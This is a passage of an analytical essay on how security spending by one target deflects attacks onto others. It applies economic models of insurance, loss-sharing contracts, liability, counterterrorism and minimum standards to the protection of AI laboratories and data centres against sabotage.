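A large laboratory could pay to make a shared supplier more secure, which would also protect the supplier's other customers. But a laboratory that gains when its rivals are short of chips has less reason to do so. It may prefer to keep a private stock of chips, which protects nobody else and, when supplies are tight, leaves fewer chips for smaller buyers even if no attack happens.

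### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no public evidence from 2025 or 2026 that intruders turned to smaller AI firms or suppliers because large laboratories had tightened their security. The case for such deflection rests on models and on comparisons with other crimes.

It may be too early to expect evidence that sabotage shifts to weaker rivals. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja still described security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that former officials, industry insiders and lawyers think it may be time to bring security at data centres closer to that of nuclear plants, which suggests that most data centres are still far from that level. If the large laboratories have not improved their security much, they will not have deflected many attacks yet.

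We can learn little about smaller AI projects from Iran's threats, since the companies it named were among the largest in the world. We can learn even less from the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, because he reports only what the American and Chinese sides did to each other.

To test whether sabotage shifts to small AI firms, researchers could compare attempted attacks per firm before and after a large laboratory makes a known change to its security. A count of attacks on small firms would not settle the question by itself, because it would double without any deflection if the number of firms doubled and each faced the same risk as before. The test would also separate firms that a particular attacker might accept as substitutes from firms that he would not, much as Gonzalez-Navarro separated thefts of the protected Ford models from thefts of other cars.

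Data to test whether sabotage shifts to weaker rivals would be hard to collect. Companies have commercial reasons to keep intrusions quiet, and a small firm with little monitoring may never detect them. Attacks deflected to such firms would therefore be the least likely to be reported. If a state disguised its sabotage as an equipment fault, the incident would not be recorded as an attack.

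## What could stop a protection race

Every remedy for a protection race rests on an assumption about how protecting one target affects the others. A policy that discourages hiring guards helps if guards mostly send attackers to other targets, but does harm if they mostly lead attackers to give up. This is why some proposed remedies contradict each other.

### Insurance that weakens the motive to harden

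Lakdawalla and Zanjani doubt that a government could tax protection against terrorism to limit the harm it does to neighbours, because people protect themselves in so many ways, from hiring guards to moving offices or emigrating. Many measures also have other uses that nobody wants to discourage. Dogs that find bombs, for example, can also find drugs. They suggest subsidising insurance instead, since an insured owner gains less by preventing a loss.

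Consider again the fence that costs 4, spares its owner an expected loss of 10 and moves losses of 8 to the neighbour. If the owner has full insurance and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss, the fence cuts his premium by 10 and he buys it. If the government pays 70% of every premium, he keeps only 3 of that saving, and the fence is no longer worth 4 to him. His neighbour makes the same calculation. Both go without fences, and each is 2 better off than with two. (The taxes that fund the subsidy take from the owners what the subsidy gives them, so the two cancel out.)

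This works only if the government pays a share of the premium. If it instead paid a fixed amount for each unit of cover, the owner would keep the whole saving of 10 and would still buy the fence.

Lakdawalla and Zanjani show that, in their model, some insurance subsidy is always worthwhile if protection harms others. A small subsidy barely distorts an efficient insurance market, while even a slight reduction in protection brings a benefit. As the subsidy grows, owners buy insurance that is worth less than it costs, at taxpayers' expense.

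If the attacker always picks the weakest target, owners keep racing unless the premium subsidy is high enough to make all of them insure fully. A subsidy also discourages protection that helps others, such as hidden transmitters in cars. Suppose a measure costs 8 and saves its owner 10, with a deflection ratio *D* of 0.2 and a protective spillover *S* of 0.6. Without a subsidy, the owner would buy it and the group would gain 6. If the government pays 70% of premiums, the owner saves only 3, so he doesn't buy it and the group loses that gain.

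Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams (2017) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about cyberattacks in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*. In their model, insurance reduces total spending on security, which draws in more attackers. They argue that the number of attackers can change quickly because a security engineer can switch between writing legitimate and malicious software, whereas a burglar with a criminal record struggles to change careers.

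Both papers find that insurance weakens protection, but they make different assumptions about attackers. Lakdawalla and Zanjani mostly hold the attackers' total resources fixed and let them choose among targets. Massacci and colleagues let the number of attackers vary but match them to targets at random, so protection never deflects attackers to other targets. A government would need to know which assumptions fit the attackers it faces before it subsidised insurance against them.

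American officials hoped that insurers would improve security by offering better terms to careful customers. Massacci and colleagues find that when losses are large, neither competing insurers nor a monopoly has a reason to reduce the harm that firms' choices do to other firms. A monopoly might gain by requiring too little protection, since more attacks would make its customers willing to pay more.

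Insurance would probably also change an AI laboratory's behaviour less than a warehouse owner's. An insurer can pay for destroyed chips, but the laboratory would still fall months behind its rivals while it waited for new ones.

### A contract to share the losses

Targets could also remove the motive to race by agreeing to share the cost of any attack. Lee studies such contracts in his model, where the attacker strikes the weakest target. In the earlier example with two targets, a successful attack costs 100, and cutting its chance of success to *p* costs 100(1 − *p*)². Racing leaves each target with an expected cost of 75.

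Now suppose they agree that whichever target escapes will pay half of the victim's loss. If each spends 6.25, an attack succeeds 75% of the time, and each expects to pay 37.5 towards the damage. The expected cost per target falls to 43.75. Neither gains by spending more, because the attacker would hit the other and they would still split the bill. Spending less would raise a target's half of the bill by more than it saved. (The contract doesn't guarantee this result. If both spend nothing, neither gains by starting alone, and each expects to lose 50.)

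A contract that fixed everyone's level of protection would be more direct, but Lee doubts that a court could measure each target's effort. He therefore makes payments depend on what happened, which works well after a successful attack because the damage shows who the victim was.

Sharing losses stops the race, but it doesn't make targets protect themselves enough to deter an attack. To do that, they must commit to stronger defences than they would want once an attack looked unlikely. Lee shows that the contract must then also reward the intended victim of a failed attack, at the others' expense. The intended victim is obvious when guards catch an intruder at the gate, but if police break up a plot months earlier, there may be no way to tell which target the plotters had in mind. Without proof of the intended target, the targets can at best coordinate their spending, which leaves them short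 of the joint optimum.

The contract also needs a penalty for leaving. In the example, a target that withdrew and spent slightly more than 6.25 would divert the attack to its former partner and owe nothing, so its cost would fall from about 44 to just over 6. Lee notes that a government can make membership compulsory for companies or cities, but nobody can force a sovereign state to join. Countries also depend heavily on intelligence services to detect plots early, which makes intended victims harder to identify.

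AI laboratories would have even more trouble with such a contract. A laboratory claiming compensation would have to prove that its failed cooling system had been sabotaged, and might have to show its rivals how the saboteur got in. The rivals would also be paying to help a competitor recover.

### Suing the owner of the fence

In principle, courts could make hardened targets pay the neighbours they expose to attack. *Optimal Liability for Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Talley, 2006) works out which payments would give everyone the right incentives when courts cannot reach the attackers. In its model, attackers can turn to peaceful activity, so hardening one target moves part of the danger to other targets and removes the rest. Targets may protect themselves too much or too little, depending on how much they harm each other and how much they neglect visitors' safety.

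Ordinary law lets injured visitors sue the owner of the building where they were hurt. In 2005, for example, a New York jury found the Port Authority principally liable for deaths and injuries in the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. But in the model, crowds attract attackers who want casualties, and visitors ignore the danger they bring to the building and to each other. Compensating them would draw more visitors and so increase that danger. The ideal rule would have injured visitors pay the owner of the damaged building, though courts are unlikely to order this. The rule would also often have owners whose buildings escaped attack pay the owner of the one that was hit, and sometimes the reverse.

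Lawsuits between targets have a partial precedent in floodwater law, because a landowner's dyke can send water onto a neighbour's land. Lakdawalla and Talley count just over twenty American states that broadly allow this and a similar number that make the landowner pay for the harm. Just under ten allow the dyke only if its benefit outweighs its cost to society, a rule that comes close to the joint optimum.

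The comparison with water fails because attackers choose where to go. A court may decide that the attacker's decision, not the neighbour's fence, caused the loss. The victim would also have to prove that the attacker would have gone elsewhere without the fence, which researchers have struggled to show even with data on thousands of crimes. Judges may also hesitate to punish a company for being too secure.

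Lakdawalla and Talley therefore prefer a mutual insurance pool, with direct compensation for injured visitors. Suppose ten owners each pay 10 into a pool and one of them then suffers an attack that does damage of 100. The pool might pay the victim 46 and return 6 to each of the other nine. Each owner that escapes has then paid 4 towards a loss that its own protection may have helped to shift onto the victim, while the victim still bears enough of the damage to have a reason to protect itself. No one has to prove which owner's protection moved the attack. But someone must set the payment, and the right amount depends on how much risk hardening one target moves to the others.

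### Acting against the attackers

A government can also reduce the danger to every target at once by finding and disrupting attackers. Private owners won't pay for this, because each would get only a small part of the benefit. In *Defense R&D Policy in the Anti-Terrorist Era*, Trajtenberg (2003) argues that the government should spend so much on this that owners no longer want to protect themselves at all.

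In his model, terrorists decide whether to strike and then choose among *n* targets. A dollar that one owner spends on its own security slightly reduces the chance of any strike, but on balance it raises the danger to the other targets. If a dollar is equally effective in both uses, a dollar that the government spends against the attackers lowers the overall chance of a strike about *n*/λ times as much as the owner's dollar does. λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the decision to strike depends on how attractive the targets are. With 100 similar targets and a λ of 0.5, the government's dollar lowers the chance of a strike about 200 times as much.

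Each of the 100 owners then cuts its own spending by two dollars for every extra dollar the government spends, which saves the owners 200 dollars in total. The next dollar saves just as much, so the government should keep adding money until owners spend nothing. Some danger may remain at that point, but it will be low enough that a first guard would cost an owner more than it saved.

Trajtenberg presents this as a benchmark and expects it to change if public money becomes more expensive to raise as spending grows. He notes that owners do spend a good deal on security, and suggests this may be because governments do too little, or because owners overestimate the danger or value the reassurance.

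The result is weaker for AI laboratories because so few are near the frontier. With three leading projects and the same λ, the government's advantage falls from 200 to 6. It disappears if a dollar spent against the attackers is less than a sixth as effective as one spent on guards. That is quite possible when the attacker is a foreign state, because a government can't dissolve another country's intelligence service the way it can arrest a criminal gang. It may still catch the people sent to do the damage, and Trajtenberg gives priority to intelligence. He estimates that a few hundred agents could have made the arrests needed to stop the September 11 attacks if the FBI had known the plan.

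When several countries face the same attackers, each would like another to act against them. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2009), in *The Interplay Between Preemptive and Defensive Counterterrorism Measures*, model two countries that first decide whether to strike the attackers and then how much to defend themselves. In the basic model, defence only moves attacks to the other country, so the two countries are jointly best off with no defence.

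With equal costs and a threat of 100, each country spends 25 on defence and has a total expected cost of 75, as in the earlier contest. A strike that halved the threat would cut each country's defence spending to 12.5 and its total expected cost to 37.5. If the strike costs 30, a country that carries it out alone gains 7.5, while the other gains 37.5 without paying for the strike. If it costs 50, neither will act alone, although a strike would leave them 25 better off in total.

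The country that finds defence more expensive has more to gain from striking. If a unit of defence costs country A twice as much as country B, a strike that halves the threat saves A about 44 and B about 28, so only A would pay 40 for it. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler think this helps explain why the United States, with its long borders, led the campaign against al-Qaida. The strike reduces wasteful defence in both countries, but there is usually still too little striking because A ignores what B gains.

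A strike can also be too dangerous to attempt. India had not struck the group Lashkar-e-Taiba in Pakistan when Bandyopadhyay and Sandler wrote, and they attribute this to the risk of nuclear war. A country would face the same problem if a nuclear power sabotaged its data centres. Excessive or brutal strikes may also create new grievances and more attackers.

Having a stake in the other target's safety could also reduce overspending. In their model, a country with people and property abroad loses something when an attack moves there, so it defends itself less. If each country in the example suffered half as much from an attack on the other as from one at home, each would spend 12.5 on defence instead of 25. AI companies that owned shares in one another, or kept copies of their work at each other's sites, would have a similar reason to spend less.

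### Minimum standards and shared warnings

A common minimum standard requires every target to buy some protection. Whether that helps depends on *D*, *S* and the price. The table uses invented figures for two neighbours. Each measure saves its buyer 10, and the last two columns show each owner's net gain or loss compared with when neither is protected.

| Measure | *D* | *S* | Price | What owners do on their own | Result without a standard | Result with a standard |
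|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for linked systems | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12 | Nobody buys | 0 | +2 |
| Fence | 0.8 | 0 | 4 | Both buy | −2 | −2 |
| Expensive guard post that only moves attacks | 1 | 0 | 12 | Nobody buys | 0 | −12 |

In the first case, each owner pays 12 to save itself 10, but also gains 4 when the neighbour buys protection. The airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's example are in the same position when screening costs 150, so a rule requiring both to screen their bags would help both.

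In the second case, the standard changes nothing because the owners are already racing, so they need a maximum instead. In the contest where two defenders each spend 25, a limit of 5 would cut each one's expected cost from 75 to 55. Lakdawalla and Talley consider a legal version in which an owner that escaped an attack would be liable only if its precautions had exceeded a set level. The proposal to leave AI data centres unfortified is also a limit on protection, though it is meant to let rivals disrupt a dangerous project. Any limit is hard to enforce on hidden defences, and few governments would want to justify one after a successful attack.

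In the third case, the standard is pure waste, because each owner pays 12 and the risk stays the same.

A minimum can still be valuable when most targets are already strong. In the earlier game with ten guards, only the tenth guard prevents the loss. If its owner can't afford it, the other nine owners could pay for it together, but each is already safe and has no selfish reason to contribute.

Standards seem best suited to hidden measures, such as monitoring for intruders, which owners buy too little of on their own. If every site were required to have monitoring, a saboteur would know to expect it everywhere, but the rule wouldn't reveal how any particular system works. He might also turn to targets the rule doesn't cover, so its benefit depends on how many of his alternatives it includes.

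Companies also share too few warnings on their own, and the effect of a warning depends on its content. A warning about a method, such as a malicious file or a false job applicant, makes that method less useful against everyone. A warning that attackers prefer a particular company could lead that company to strengthen its defenses and push the attackers toward others, as Sandler fears when governments share intelligence. It would be sensible to share warnings about methods widely and to give the names of likely targets mainly to the police and the companies concerned.

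### What AI developers and host countries have

AI developers have more arrangements for sharing information than for sharing losses. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The American government's *AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a national centre to share information about threats to AI security. It also called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, but these would be mainly for military and intelligence work and would not cover many of the commercial sites that a saboteur might choose instead.

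Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, which brings them government support during serious incidents. Russia goes further by ranking sites in tiers for protection, but it largely leaves owners in the lowest tier to defend themselves. If attacks move from the first tier to the third, private spending on security could rise.

Google DeepMind warned in the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that the social value of certain measures is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied", and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. The concern is mainly theft. If one developer secures a dangerous model and another lets an equally dangerous one leak, the public is little safer.

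Sabotage creates a different incentive because the owner of a wrecked data centre bears much of the loss. Guards are therefore worth buying even if no other laboratory has them, and may be worth more if rival laboratories are poorly guarded. A laboratory could wait for others to protect their models from theft before protecting its own, and still join a race to protect its buildings.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does little about either problem directly. The voluntary agreement between President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). None of these sets a common level of protection against outside attack. But an auditor who could compare several companies' defences in confidence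 might supply some of the proof that Lee thinks a court could not obtain. The companies would first have to agree on what the auditor should check, and any of them could still leave the accord.

### Cooperation among rivals

AI laboratories have reasons not to cooperate that airlines and shops mostly lack. An airline benefits when other airlines screen their bags, and neighbouring shops rarely have secrets that would ruin them if shared. A laboratory may gain customers and time when a rival is attacked. Reporting an intrusion in detail could also show competitors how the laboratory's systems work and show other attackers where they are weak. Cooperation is even harder between countries, because the suspected saboteur may be the government of the competitor's home country.

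These are good reasons to doubt that laboratories will share losses, but weaker reasons to doubt that they will share warnings. American banks also compete and keep secrets, yet they have exchanged information about threats through a common centre since 1999. There are also few leading AI developers, and an agreement among six companies is easier to reach and monitor than one among thousands of shops. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to share some information, although that promise is easier to keep when the information is not embarrassing.

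Governments can require more from companies under their own laws. The American government could set a minimum security standard for American laboratories and pay for it at projects too small to afford it, but it could not bind a Chinese laboratory or a host country in the Gulf. If the standard moved attacks abroad, the American government would have little reason to consider the harm unless American companies owned the sites there.

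Sharing the cost of protecting common suppliers is probably the easiest first step. If three laboratories in one country depend on the same power station, the government can split the cost of guarding it among them without asking them to reveal their secrets.
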